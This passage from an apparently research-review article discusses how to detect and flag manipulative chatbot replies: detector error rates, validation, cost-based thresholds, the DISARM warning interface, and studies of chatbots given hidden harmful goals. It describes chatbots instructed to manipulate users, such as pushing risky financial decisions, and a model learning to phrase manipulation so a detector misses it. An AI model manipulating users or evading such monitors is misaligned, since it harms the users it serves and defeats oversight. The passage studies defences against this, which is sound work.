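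Using flags as a training signal is riskier. If a developer penalises a model for every flagged reply, 495 of the 575 penalties in the example would be for harmless replies. The model could learn never to mention a customer's money worries, even when they are a good reason to choose the cheaper option. It could also learn to manipulate in words that the detector misses, a doubt that also applies to the Llama model that Jose and colleagues retrained. Checking for this requires human labels that were not used in training.

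A detector that sends warnings to users must raise very few false alarms, because users can't check a warning against the operator's instructions. If each harmless reply has a 5% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten harmless replies has a 40% chance of at least one false warning. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per reply.

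### Validating a detector before use

A developer should first write down who will act on a flag, what they will do, and what happens if the flag is wrong. These answers determine which errors matter and what the label has to mean. A reviewer who will read the whole conversation can work with the label "may contain false urgency", while a regulator who might fine the operator needs evidence of a hidden goal.

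Next, the developer should have people label a random sample of the replies the detector will examine, along with the customers' messages. A published score can't supply the base rate or the false-alarm rate for these replies because it comes from other texts, often from a balanced set. A random sample will contain few manipulative replies, so to measure recall the developer can add replies that the detector scored highly, as long as the calculation gives them less weight. The final test should exclude the replies used to choose the threshold.

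The developer should also report results for each technique, because an overall figure can hide a failure on a rarer technique. If the detector in the example caught 76 of 80 replies with false urgency but only 4 of 20 that use a customer's disclosure against them, its overall recall would still be 80%.

The developer can then choose a threshold by comparing costs. The middle row of the table below shows the detector from the example, and the other rows show invented results for a lower and a higher threshold. Reviewing a flag costs £2, and the last three columns give the total cost for different estimates of the harm from a missed case.

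| Threshold | Cases caught | Flags | Flags that are right | Total if a miss costs £10 | Total if a miss costs £50 | Total if a miss costs £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 1,580 | 6% | £3,210 | £3,410 | £5,660 |
| Middle | 80 | 575 | 14% | £1,350 | £2,150 | £11,150 |
| High | 50 | 100 | 50% | £700 | £2,700 | £25,200 |

Each threshold performs best in one of the three columns, so no single setting is best for every tactic. Choosing by F1 would mean using the high threshold in all three cases, because F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. The same reasoning supports the lower threshold that Jiang and colleagues recommend for customers in difficulty, since a missed case is likely to hurt them more.

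The developer should label a new sample whenever the assistant's model or system prompt changes. Reusing the old error rates assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's replies, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cautions against taking this for granted. If the detector is itself a prompted model, the developer should also label a new sample when the provider updates it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues compare their labelling model with the majority vote of three people before launch and keep checking it against human labels afterwards.

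### Showing flags to users

DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues presented in October 2026, is the most direct test of notices to users. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under suspect replies name emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users can open a tag to see how the tactic may work on them and which hidden incentive it may serve. An early version also had a permanent panel listing every tactic so far, but the researchers removed it after most of the 12 people in a pilot ignored it or found it overwhelming.

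In the main study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as getting someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal for those who used an ordinary chat window and 3.3 points for those who used DISARM.

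This is a large effect, especially since a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning did little in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. DISARM's users also learned which phrase to distrust and what the chatbot's goal might be, which may explain the difference. But the DISARM study measured a change in belief, while the e-book experiment measured which book people chose.

The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, not from a detector, so the result shows what flags can achieve when they are correct. Smith and colleagues also tested the whole interface at once, with no group that saw only the opening notice, so we can't tell how much the tags added to a general warning.

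Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so anyone who distrusted all its advice would have counted as a success. With an honest assistant, the same distrust could make people reject good advice. The pilot gives some reason to worry about this, because none of its 12 participants rejected a tag outright, and people who accept correct tags may accept wrong ones too. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants' belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart also fell further in the DISARM group.

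A follow-up study could randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative assistant, and to see no tags, correct tags, or tags with a real detector's error rate. It should measure how often people reject good advice as well as how often they resist bad advice.

Users may also need help deciding what to do about a tag. Participants with DISARM continued without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along more often also moved further towards its goal, though this may be because people who were already easier to persuade resisted less.

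### What a flag claims

A flag, like an annotator's label, means only that a reply probably fits a definition. An experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows that the number of flags can be only loosely related to influence on users. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. They told one version to use manipulative tactics and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group read information cards instead. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India.

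The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies by the version instructed to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version. In those conversations, both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but the two didn't differ significantly, so a flag rate more than three times as high didn't lead to a detectably larger effect. In finance and health, the version instructed to manipulate did do better on some measures, so the researchers conclude only that the frequency of tactics doesn't consistently predict success.

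People also changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The model may have used fear appeals when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that they backfire. The researchers also didn't adjust these results for the number of comparisons they made.

Flagging errors could have made any real link between tactics and success look weaker than it is. A language model counted the tactics, and its precision was 0.93 on clear examples but 0.70 on a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version had flagged. If it often flagged harmless replies and missed manipulative ones, the number of flags would predict belief change less well than the true number of tactics would. A study that assigned tactics at random and had people confirm that each one was present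 would test the link more clearly.
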